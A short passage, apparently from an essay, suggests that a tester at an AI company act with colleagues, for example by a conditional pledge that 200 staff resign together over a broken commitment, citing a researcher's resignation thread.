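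She could also act with her colleagues instead of staying quietly or walking out alone. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, Coxon urged researchers at the companies to use the moment to demand different conditions, and not to keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway. A company can easily replace one tester but would struggle to replace 200 at once. Carol could promise to resign over a particular broken commitment if 199 colleagues promise the same. If too few sign, she has lost only some of her manager's goodwill, and she still has to decide whether to leave alone.
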